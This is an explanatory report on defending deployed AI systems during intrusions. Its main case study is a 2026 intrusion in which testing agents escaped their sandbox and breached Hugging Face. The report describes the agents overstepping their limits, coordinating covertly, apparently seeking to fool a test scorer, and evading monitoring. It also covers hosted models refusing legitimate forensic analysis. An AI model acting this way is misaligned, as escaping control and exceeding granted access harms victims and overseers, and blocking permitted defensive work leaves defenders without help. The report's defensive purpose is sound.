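# Detecting, isolating and verifying: how a running AI system is defended during an intrusion

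## What are the parts of a running AI system, and what does it mean for one to be compromised?

Intrusion response for AI systems means detecting an outsider who has broken into the computers that run an AI model, stopping them from getting further, and then confirming that the model and the software around it are still what their operator installed. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security, because a deployed language model relies on servers, networks and user accounts like any other online service. It also relies on things most services lack: a file of learned numbers that can be hundreds of gigabytes in size, specialised chips that many users share, and programs that take instructions in plain English.

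An intrusion is an outsider's unauthorised access to part of a computer system. A component is compromised once the intruder can read what it holds, change it, or make it act against the operator's wishes. The damage depends on which component is compromised, and a single request passes through many of them.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a user types a question into a chat application. The application sends it over an encrypted connection to a gateway, ideally the only part of the system that faces the internet. The gateway checks the request's access token, a short string of data that an identity system issues after login to record who the holder is and what they may do. This check keeps intruders out only while tokens stay with their owners, since an intruder with a stolen token also passes it. Red Hat (2025), which sells such a gateway for language models,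 nonetheless presents the check as an effective barrier to unauthorised access.

Many operators then run the text through a safety filter, a smaller model or a set of rules that looks for requests they do not want to serve. The text then goes to the inference server, the program that runs the model. In vLLM, an open-source inference server, several processes share the work. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, one process receives the request and cuts the text into numbered fragments, another decides which requests to compute next, and one worker per accelerator does the computing. An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A system with eight accelerators can have 17 processes. Each worker loads its share of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, into its accelerator's memory. A model with 405 billion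 parameters has about 810 gigabytes of weights, or roughly 50 gigabytes on each of sixteen accelerators.

The answer travels back the same way, often through a second filter. If the model works as an agent, its output may instead be an instruction to use a tool, for example to search a database, run code or send an email. A tool connector carries out the instruction using its own credentials and returns the result to the model as more text.

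Logs should record all of this. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, lists what to keep: the identity behind each request, the prompt, the response, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. Raw responses matter more here than in other software because a model may not give the same output twice, so an investigator can't rely on replaying a request to see what happened.

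Protection is often weaker behind the gateway. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, describes traffic between its machines as insecure by default and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. The server's access key protects only some of its functions. Anyone who can reach the server can use the others, which include operational controls. Dynamo, a serving system from NVIDIA, likewise sends requests from its front end to its workers unencrypted unless the operator configures encryption. Defense therefore depends mostly on the gateway and the isolated network, and the serving software does little to stop an intruder who gets past both.

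### What stands behind the request

Users never see most of the system. A data pipeline collects and converts documents, either for training or for the model to look up while answering. A training cluster, a large group of linked accelerators, produces the weights. A model store keeps the finished files, which inference servers fetch when they start. A secrets store holds the passwords, tokens and keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. The control plane consists of the software and accounts that start, stop, configure and grant access to every other component.

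In many deployments the control plane is Kubernetes, which manages containers. A container is a program packaged with its libraries and settings. It runs apart from other programs but shares the machine's operating system with them. The operator declares what should run, and Kubernetes chooses the machines (called nodes), starts the containers, gives them the secrets they need and replaces any that fail.

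Google's Secure AI Framework divides an AI system into four regions: data, infrastructure, model and application. CoSAI divides it into fourteen levels, listing tools, memory, network entry points and the identity layer separately. Four regions are enough for assigning responsibilities. The finer division is more useful during an intrusion because a defender can disconnect a tool or revoke an identity, but cannot disconnect "infrastructure".

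### The core

The core of a running AI system consists of the parts whose alteration would make the whole system untrustworthy: model weights, serving software, configuration, safety filters, signing keys and logs. A compromised chat window endangers the people who use it, but if the core is compromised, the operator can no longer trust the system's answers or its records of what it did.

| Part of the core | What an intruder gains by altering it |
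|---|---|
| Model weights | Different behaviour for every user, perhaps only when a chosen trigger phrase appears |
| Serving software | Sight of every prompt and answer, and the power to change either while the weights stay intact |
| Configuration | A different model version, set of tools or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) |
| Safety filters | Answers the operator meant to block, or refusals of legitimate requests |
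| Signing keys | A way to pass off altered files as the operator's own |
| Logs | Concealment, or a false trail |

Two cryptographic tools help expose such changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing the file changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A hash that the operator records to detect later changes is called a measurement. To create a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key made the signature and that the file has not changed since. Neither tool shows that the file was safe to begin with. If someone plants a backdoor in a model before the operator takes the hash, the model will pass every later check.

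In a self-assessment, Google Cloud asks customers whether they have a complete inventory of their models, datasets and code, and whether anyone could tamper with them undetected. The inventory has to come first, because defenders can't use a hash to check a file they don't know exists.

Besides altering the core, an intruder may want to steal information or disrupt the service. A thief copies weights, user conversations or credentials and leaves the system working. Disruption stops the service or slows it down. These aims correspond to the traditional security properties of confidentiality (theft), integrity (alteration) and availability (disruption). Nobody can recall stolen weights, so containment helps only until the copying is complete. An operator with a clean copy can reverse an alteration, but may not notice it for months. Disruption is usually obvious at once. Theft can also lead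 to the other two, since an intruder can use a stolen signing key to alter the system, and a defender who shuts down the service to stop a theft also disrupts it.

CoSAI's list of AI incidents covers more than compromises, including biased outputs and gradual loss of accuracy. These failures can be serious, but they can occur with every component intact. They are evidence of compromise only when an intruder's change explains them.

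### Privilege levels, and why the higher ones win

What an intruder can do to a component also depends on the rights that come with the foothold. From least to most powerful, the usual levels are:

1. Application. The intruder controls one program, such as the inference server, and can do whatever that program may do.
2. Container. The intruder controls everything packaged with that program, including the secrets delivered to it.
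3. Operating system. An administrator of the machine can ordinarily read and change the files and memory of every container on it.
4. Hypervisor. This software divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and whoever controls it controls all of them.
5. Firmware. This code sits in the machine's chips and circuit boards, runs before the operating system, and can survive a complete reinstallation.
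6. Cluster administrator. This account decides what runs on every machine in the cluster.
7. Identity system. It issues the accounts and tokens that everything else accepts, so an intruder who controls it can become anyone, cluster administrators included.

Privileged access means administrator-level rights over a machine, a cluster or the system that issues identities: roughly, level three and upwards.

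On a single machine, a higher level overrides a lower one because programs cannot inspect the hardware independently. When a checking program opens the weights file to compute its hash, the operating system supplies the contents. An intruder who controls the operating system can supply the original file to the checker and a different one to the accelerator, and the check passes. A better checker would not help, since the intruder can rewrite it. Cluster administrators and identity systems can override a machine without breaking into it, by instructing it to run a new container with full rights over its host.

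The ladder has exceptions. On rented cloud hardware, the customer's cluster administrator normally cannot control the provider's hypervisor or firmware. This is one reason remote attestation, a signed report of the software a machine has loaded, starts from the hardware.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A hash check only compares two strings, but when it runs inside an ordinary container, its trusted computing base includes the checking program, the operating system, any hypervisor and the firmware, along with every account that can change them. A smaller base is easier to examine and has fewer places where an intruder can interfere.

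An intruder seldom starts with high-level access. Moving from the first compromised component to others, typically with credentials found along the way, is called lateral movement. A component's blast radius is everything an intruder can reach from it using the credentials and connections there. A minor monitoring script that holds a cluster administrator's token has a far larger blast radius than an inference server that holds no credentials, even if the server costs a thousand times as much to run.

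### The stages of incident response

The standard American reference for handling intrusions is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a version from 2012. The old version described a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; then a review. According to the new edition, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot leave the lessons until the end.

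The 2025 revision organises the work under six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Organisations continuously use lessons from all six to improve. CoSAI adapts the Functions for AI operators. Govern includes deciding who may push new weights into production, Identify includes keeping inventories of datasets and prompts, and Respond includes replacing a suspect model with a safe earlier copy.

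A response runs roughly in this order. Monitoring turns up something odd, analysts examine it, and they declare an incident if it meets criteria set in advance. Containment stops the intruder, who is still present, from reaching more of the system. It may involve quarantine, which cuts one component off from the others while keeping it available for examination. Eradication removes the intruder's programs, accounts, credentials and ways back in. Recovery restores normal service from copies that the team has checked. Nelson and colleagues accept that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods the team never fully uncovered. Such an attacker may still have control at the firmware level of the ladder.

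They also warn against following the sequence automatically. Watching an intruder can yield evidence, but it delays containment and gives the intruder time to gain more access.

### What AI systems change

Disconnecting one suspect machine can halt a whole copy of the model and interrupt users who had nothing to do with the intrusion. This is because the inference server interleaves many users' requests on the same accelerator chips, and a large model's weights are spread over several chips. The machine's memory may also hold fragments of several customers' conversations, which complicates any later examination.

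Model files are harder to preserve and examine as evidence than ordinary log files. CoSAI recommends taking forensic copies, including the weights, before containment. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts containment before investigation and calls for teams to be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A team can do both with ordinary log files, but reading an 810-gigabyte model file at one gigabyte per second takes over 13 minutes, during which an intruder who is still connected can keep working. Microsoft's order looks like the safer default where a clean copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Investigators also cannot check the weights for malicious content by reading them, as they would source code.

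Some components act on natural language. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will later read, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the attacker controls its tools without having stolen a password or exploited a software bug. The access logs show an authorised agent using its authorised credentials. Repairs are also harder to confirm. Outputs vary from run to run, so a single passed test is weak evidence that a fix worked, and Microsoft advises a period of observation after each one.

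AI platforms routinely process files from outsiders. Datasets and model files can contain code or trigger it when a program loads them, so the data pipeline may run an outsider's code before anyone has looked at the file. The intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) began this way when a malicious dataset reached a processing worker, and it then spread to cloud and cluster credentials. The credentials that a pipeline's workers hold determine how close the pipeline is to the weights, though it can look peripheral on a map of the system.

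## What did a real intrusion into an AI platform look like to its defenders?

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, intruders entered its production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Less than 13 hours after running their first command there, they had administrator access on several clusters. The intruders were AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and no human directed their individual steps. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and the agents had broken out of the isolated test environment.

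When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not say which model powered the agents. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. On 27 July Hugging Face published a far longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) likened it to a crash course in modern attack techniques. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Three companies' accounts cover the rest of the report in more detail: ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security-testing firm SecureLayer7.

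### From one dataset to several clusters

The recovered record runs from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July and contains about 17,600 actions. noze gives the daily counts:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment, setting up a channel for commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
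| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through clusters and into the internal network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, attempts to keep access, removing traces |

Saturday's total averages more than five actions a minute over 24 hours. Much of the activity on the first two days was outside Hugging Face. After escaping, the agents took over a publicly reachable code-testing service that a third party hosted on Modal, a cloud provider. They ran the rest of the campaign from there, although that machine had no direct network route to Hugging Face's clusters. They spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to the passages of the report that skybrian copied in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

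The agents got in by uploading a dataset. Hugging Face uses programs called workers, which run inside its production cluster, to open uploaded datasets automatically and show people samples of their contents. The agents' dataset had settings that pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker read those files and returned their contents, including the passwords and tokens it used to reach other services. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could refer to, but that restriction didn't cover files on the worker's own disk. A second flaw, in the code that interpreted dataset settings, then let the agents run their own commands.

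In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both flaws as ways to run code. Later accounts distinguish them, and OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the first dataset only leaked files. A monitor that watches for unfamiliar programs would probably have missed the leak, because the worker was running only Hugging Face's own software.

Once the agents could run commands, they advanced mainly by using existing permissions. Cloud providers give each machine an internal address, called a metadata service, where its software can collect temporary credentials. Containers at Hugging Face could reach that address, so the agents collected the machine's credentials and used them to pose as one of the cluster's nodes. Hatagale adds that a storage component's account could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and that no rule blocked containers with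 full access to the machine they ran on. According to noze, the agents started such a container at 19:53 UTC on Saturday and became administrators of the node. They then set up containers across eleven nodes that were automatically replaced when deleted, so deleting them one at a time would not have worked.

At 22:43 the intruders used a single stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters. They spent Sunday using what they had collected to get into the internal network and the source code.

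The agents' test was based on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities that a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, compiled for measuring AI systems. Hugging Face believes the agents guessed that it hosted the solutions and came to steal them. The customer content they read there consisted of five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an older benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

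Their investigation also shows how little the victim could see of the intruder. The passages that skybrian copied from Hugging Face's report describe "an autonomous AI agent", but about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted stolen credentials on the board, so others could use them even after the run of the agent that posted them had ended.

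### The credentials that widened the damage

Hugging Face concluded that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. The worst was in a connector, an internal tool for managing access to Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all the clusters and, through a configuration mistake, had placed its account in the group that Kubernetes exempts from restrictions. A compromised worker could read that credential, which gave administrator access to everything the connector reached. Hatagale reports that the agents gained access to two clusters within one second, and OpenAI found that they had used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. If each cluster had had its own credential, stealing one would have given access to only that cluster.

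The agents also found a signing key among the secrets that compromised programs could read. Hugging Face's services used that key to verify identity tokens, so an intruder who held it could forge new ones. Revoking stolen tokens doesn't prevent forgery, so the defender has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one. OpenAI's report describes the agents using a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

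A compromised worker could also reach a third credential, for the company's private network. Hatagale traces this credential and the connector credential to one stored secret containing 136 keys. The network credential let the agents add machines they chose to the internal network, including the code-testing service outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face protected its source code partly by limiting which networks could connect to it. That protection stopped working once an outside machine could join an accepted network.

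Other restrictions held. The cloud provider's permission rules blocked every real change the agents tried to make to cloud resources, according to Hatagale, and the agents sent their destructive commands in a trial mode that alters nothing. They opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code and triggered the automatic tests that run on such drafts, but the change never entered the product. One agent had only the temporary credentials of a worker's node. It could read information about that node and the container on it, but Kubernetes denied its request for the cluster's stored secrets. The connector credential, used against the same software that weekend, gave access to whole clusters because Hugging Face had given it broader permissions.

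### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face said in July that AI-assisted detection had exposed the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate likely threats from routine noise in its security logs, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The later report also described a failure in this system. ZenML explains that it had connected the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but rated the alert too low and did not page the on-call team, so Hugging Face lost response time.

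The two accounts fit together if recognising an attack and alerting a person are separate steps. The software recognised the attack but failed to alert a person. Hugging Face had hinted at this failure in its first disclosure. The agents had done most of their work on a Saturday and a Sunday, and the company's list of repairs included making sure that a serious alert would page someone within minutes, "any day of the week".

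noze gives another explanation, that the separate signals never came together while the attack was running. That conflicts with the first disclosure, with ZenML and with Hatagale, who calls the problem "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". The escalation failure is the better-supported reading. It also calls for a different repair, since a company whose software has already recognised an attack gains little from collecting more signals if nobody sees the result.

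The harm caused by the delay is harder to estimate because Hugging Face's first disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The record ends on Monday at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut network access and more than 39 hours after the agents became administrators of several clusters. A response on Saturday evening might have prevented much of what happened on Sunday.

The agents' behaviour made them hard to follow even after an alert. Most of their 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and the few that mattered were scattered among thousands of failures. Only 56 actions, about 0.3 percent, copied data out. The agents passed instructions and results through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of running their own command server. When defenders or network rules blocked one route, they moved to another. A filter that looks for connections to disreputable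 addresses would not have flagged most of this traffic.

### Cutting off, rebuilding and checking

Once people were involved, they found that the agents had got in through the component that interpreted dataset settings, so they shut it down and cut internal network access. Hugging Face also worked with the outside provider to close the code-testing service that the agents were using as a base, and retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that machine in the process. The investigators based the timeline on these logs and then checked it against Hugging Face's records. Without the logs, the team would have had to work mainly from the traces that the agents left on Hugging Face's systems.

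The disclosure and the later accounts describe the rest of the response:

- Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes first and later, as a precaution, rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch.
- It replaced the network keys, cloud keys, database passwords and signing keys, including those of clusters that the agents had not directly entered. Where it could, it moved programs from stored secrets to workload identity, an arrangement in which the platform vouches for a program and issues it short-lived credentials.
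- It gave each cluster its own connector credential, blocked containers from the metadata service and tightened the rules on which containers may start.
- It added critical alerts for suspicious patterns of behaviour, along with tools that flag a token when someone uses it from an unexpected place.
- It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, brought in outside forensic specialists, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

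Hugging Face replaced credentials even in clusters that the agents had not entered. Copying a password leaves the original in place, so the investigators could not be sure that they had found every copy. Hugging Face accepted more disruption so that the repair would depend less on a complete investigation.

Hugging Face then checked the container images and software packages it had published, and they matched their expected digests, the hashes on record for them. This is strong evidence that nobody had tampered with them if the record was stored somewhere the agents never reached. But the agents had gained write access to source code and to parts of the cluster, and if they could also change the recorded digests, an altered package would still match.

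Hugging Face made a weaker claim about the models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications) that users had uploaded. In July it said only that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with the public ones. Its later report, according to Schneier's excerpt, stated outright that the agents had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages beyond the five datasets, and that the only customer records they had read were metadata about searches. In support, noze adds that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and that network records rule out bulk copying.

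### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

A person could not realistically read all 17,600 actions, especially as the agents had compressed and disguised many of their messages, so Hugging Face turned to commercial AI models, which their developers run and customers access over the internet. Much of the work failed immediately because analysing an attack requires submitting the real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked those requests. ZenML says the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic, and that the guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

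The guardrails could not easily tell a defender from an attacker. A request to decode malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from a rival attacker who wants to reuse it, and an attacker can easily imitate an honest explanation. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it had no time to negotiate an exception during an emergency.

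So Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran a compressed version from NVIDIA on its own infrastructure. The model worked out how the agents had disguised their stored data and found the key in the agents' own logs. With the key, investigators recovered about four times as many stolen secrets as a plain text search had found. This mattered for containment as well as for reconstructing the attack, because defenders who don't know that a credential was stolen will cancel it only if they replace every credential.

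The logs were full of working passwords and tokens, and running the model locally also avoided putting them on yet another company's computers. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, though this is not a measured comparison. Errors are likely in an analysis of this size. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar volume of records at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

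Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. The main attacking model was an unreleased one whose developer had switched off its safeguards to test it. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had supposed that the attacker was using either a hosted model tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model.

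### What OpenAI's report confirms

OpenAI could see the attack through the agents' own activity. Its report supports most of Hugging Face's account of how the intrusion spread: the entry through dataset processing, the connector credential, the forged token, the use of the private network and the draft code change. OpenAI also reports that the agents ran commands on 41 production workers. It estimates that they went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and Hatagale's reading of Hugging Face's report gives almost the same figure.

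The match between the two investigations is persuasive because part of it was accidental. Each company found pieces of the other's case before either knew the cases were connected. On 20 July, while tracing an intrusion by its own agents into its systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. It contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had separately found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

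Their accounts differ on the extent of the damage:

| | Hugging Face's account, as relayed | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes under administrator control | Eleven | At least one |
| Clusters | Administrator access to several | Administrator-equivalent access to one, and a container with full access to its host in another |
| Private data | Five datasets of customer content | Rows from private datasets, private archives and four private code repositories |
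| Changes to source code | Write access, but no unauthorised changes found | A change to one private repository, in a draft that never reached production |

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. "At least one" node is a minimum, so it does not contradict eleven. The rows and archives may belong to the five datasets, and the code repositories were Hugging Face's own, so they do not count as customer content. OpenAI says the branch containing the draft change no longer exists, so a review of the surviving code would not have found it. The number of clusters is harder to reconcile. OpenAI describes the connector access as read-only, enough to list what the cluster contained, whereas in the readings of Hugging Face's report, the same credential gave full control. A defender planning for a similar theft should assume full control, because Hugging Face had attached those rights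 to the credential.

Hugging Face is the only source for several other findings, including how its software detected the attack, why nobody was paged, the refusals by hosted models, the rebuilding of the clusters, and the comparison of published images and packages with their digests. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and did not examine Hugging Face's systems, so they cannot confirm these findings. OpenAI's records can show what its agents did, but only Hugging Face has vouched for the state of its systems after the agents were gone.

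## How do defenders notice an intrusion while it is happening?

Hugging Face's software detected the July intrusion but failed to page anyone. To notice an intruder in time, defenders need a record of what the intruder did and a way to pick it out from millions of ordinary records. A person or program then has to react before the damage spreads.

### What the records show and what they miss

The most detailed records, or telemetry, come from the machine itself. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. A sensor that logs system calls can detect a data-processing worker starting a command shell, which it normally has no reason to do. Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, mapped its detection rules onto the Hugging Face intrusion and recommends watching for this behavior. Detecting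 the file leak that came first would have required a sensor that tracked which files the worker opened. An intruder with administrator rights can switch the sensor off.

Kubernetes can keep an audit log of requests to the control plane, recording which account made each request and whether Kubernetes allowed it. The log can show an account reading one stored secret after another, checking what it is permitted to do, or starting a container with full rights over its host. It does not cover what a program does inside its container, and requests made with a stolen credential appear under the owner's name. Elastic therefore advises pairing the audit log with records from a host sensor, which can detect the theft of a credential before the audit log shows its use from somewhere else.

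Identity and cloud logs record logins, issued tokens and actions in cloud accounts, but the number of alarming entries is a poor guide to the danger. In October 2026 Microsoft described a campaign by Storm-0940, a hacking group it links to China. Over five days the group tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, causing more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. It also used credentials stolen from a backup application that customers had authorised to access their Microsoft 365 accounts. These credentials worked without a person logging in, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. A defender who only counted failed logins would have missed this more dangerous attack. A better sign is the use of a credential from an address that has never used it before.

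Network flow records list which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used network monitoring to detect an intrusion by AI agents it was testing, rather than by outsiders. On 28 July the monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where connections come from. Staff found that agents had been targeting real people and organisations since 25 July, so discovery had taken about three days. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* attributes the alert to an agent's use of Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An ordinary connection to GitHub would have looked legitimate, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents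 Breached Security Rules* (2026), staff contained the activity within an hour of discovering it.

Accelerators report their load, memory use, temperature and power draw, which can expose an intruder using the chips for other work. Some intruders do break in to steal computing time. Microsoft (2026) describes intruders who got into Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows, and installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. But someone copying model weights from storage uses the disk and the network and may never use an accelerator. On a busy inference server, user demand also varies enough to hide a modest amount of extra work.

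Prompts and answers are the most direct evidence that someone is steering an agent through hidden instructions, but they don't reveal an intruder who copies the model's files without sending it a prompt. The gateway that collects them can also be compromised. Microsoft investigated such a compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway commonly used between applications and model providers. Whoever controls such a gateway may be able to alter the record of what passed through it.

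A decoy credential is a password or token that no program or employee needs. The defender leaves it where an intruder would look and raises an alarm if anyone uses it. Many intruders probably would look, since attackers collected more credentials once inside in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts, according to Microsoft data reported in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). At Hugging Face, a decoy among the 136 keys in one stored secret could have exposed the agents the first time they tried it. Decoys produce few false alarms, mostly when an employee or a security scan tries one by mistake. They don't help against an intruder who takes only what is needed, and they don't alert the defender when someone copies a decoy without using it.

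### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

A known-pattern rule raises an alert when activity matches a description that someone wrote in advance. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a machine or an account, then reports departures from it. Rules are easier to understand and test, but they miss methods that nobody has described. Anomaly detectors can catch those methods, but they also raise more alerts about activity that is new but harmless. They can also learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already present during the learning period.

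Normal activity is especially hard to define on an AI platform. Researchers run unfamiliar code every day, and legitimate agents install packages, open shells and retry failed commands much as an attacking agent does.

Attackers seem to rely on familiar methods even when they use AI. Paubox, an email-security company, relays a finding from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches: fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved techniques with one known precedent or none. That favours rules, provided they describe something an attacker can't easily change. A rule that looks for one program or one web address stops working as soon as the attacker picks another. Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

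- A worker or web service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder.
- A program collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A newly created program, or one connected with an AI agent, contacts an unusual destination.

Elastic advises keeping these alerts on even when the program responsible is an approved agent. An attacker can replace a tool in seconds but usually still needs credentials to go further. Elastic bases its case for the rules on public descriptions of the intrusion, not on Hugging Face's internal records, and doesn't claim complete coverage.

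AI agents also leave traces that a careful person would avoid. They repeat actions that have already succeeded, or follow a skilled step with a malformed command. Elastic treats these as supporting evidence only. A tired engineer or a broken script can produce the same pattern.

### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate intrusion detector produces mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out this base-rate problem in 1999.

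Suppose a system produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. That share is called precision:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, improving *d* from 99% to 100% adds one true alert per 10 million events. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends almost entirely on *f*, which would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alerts to be real.

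Requiring two sensors to agree can help enormously. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same harmless event only once in a million times, and precision rises to about 91%. The gain shrinks quickly if they tend to make the same mistakes:

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
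| Two sensors, where the second repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

Real sensors are rarely independent, because one harmless event can set off several. A software release introduces new programs, connections and account activity within the same few minutes. A backup job reads thousands of files and sends a lot of data across the network. Two products may also use the same log or the same published list of attack methods, so an attacker who avoids one will probably avoid both. A host sensor and a decoy credential make a better pair, because a software release will rarely cause a program to try a password it has no use for.

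The calculation counts events, but defenders need to catch intrusions. If all 100 malicious events belong to one intruder, a single alert that someone takes seriously may be enough. Defenders can therefore accept missing more malicious events in exchange for fewer false alarms. A sensor that catches only 10% of malicious events but wrongly flags one harmless event in a million would produce about 10 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. If each malicious event had an independent chance of being caught, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 3 in 100,000. In practice the risk is higher because a sensor that misses a technique once will usually miss it again, so defenders need strict alerts on several kinds of behaviour.

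### The time available

A defender who checks a system every *T* seconds will notice a lasting change after *T*/2 seconds on average, and after *T* seconds at worst. The defender must then triage the alert, deciding whether it is real and urgent, before containing the intrusion. The checks may miss a temporary change. If they run every five minutes, a container that exists for 30 seconds has only a 1 in 10 chance of being present for one. Continuous recording avoids this problem, although the records still have to reach whoever examines them.

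In December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider that gave defenders almost no time to react. About seven minutes after the first recovered command, the attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had placed web shells, small programs that accept commands through a web server, on three neighbouring servers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attackers collected data, spread through the network and set up communication routes in overlapping steps. When direct connections out of the network failed, they built a relay through another internal machine within minutes.

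The following table compares three possible response times with that intrusion. The triage times come from Elastic, which advertises that its security team cut triage from 30 minutes to under 3 by automating it. The check intervals and action times are assumptions.

| Check interval | Average wait | Triage | Action | Total | State of the intrusion by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | 5 min | 65 min | Data queried and three more servers compromised |
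| 5 min | 2.5 min | 3 min | 5 min | 10.5 min | Data queried, spread probably under way |
| 1 min | 0.5 min | 3 min | 1 min | 4.5 min | First server compromised |

Even the fastest of these leaves the attackers in control of the first server, and it works only if the first check produces a useful alert. Microsoft's 60-minute target for a first containment action would have been far too slow here. To act within five minutes, an operator has to authorise some containment steps in advance, so that software can take them without waiting for approval.

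Microsoft connected the operation to CyberStrikeAI, an AI-driven tool made for authorised security testing, but could not tell how much of the work the AI did. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports that Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions but did not confirm that they involved the same tool. The operation's fast trial and error left a large trail of rejected credentials and blocked connections. Microsoft advises defenders to watch for a failed attempt followed by a different method, because this pattern can reveal an attacker before any attempt succeeds.

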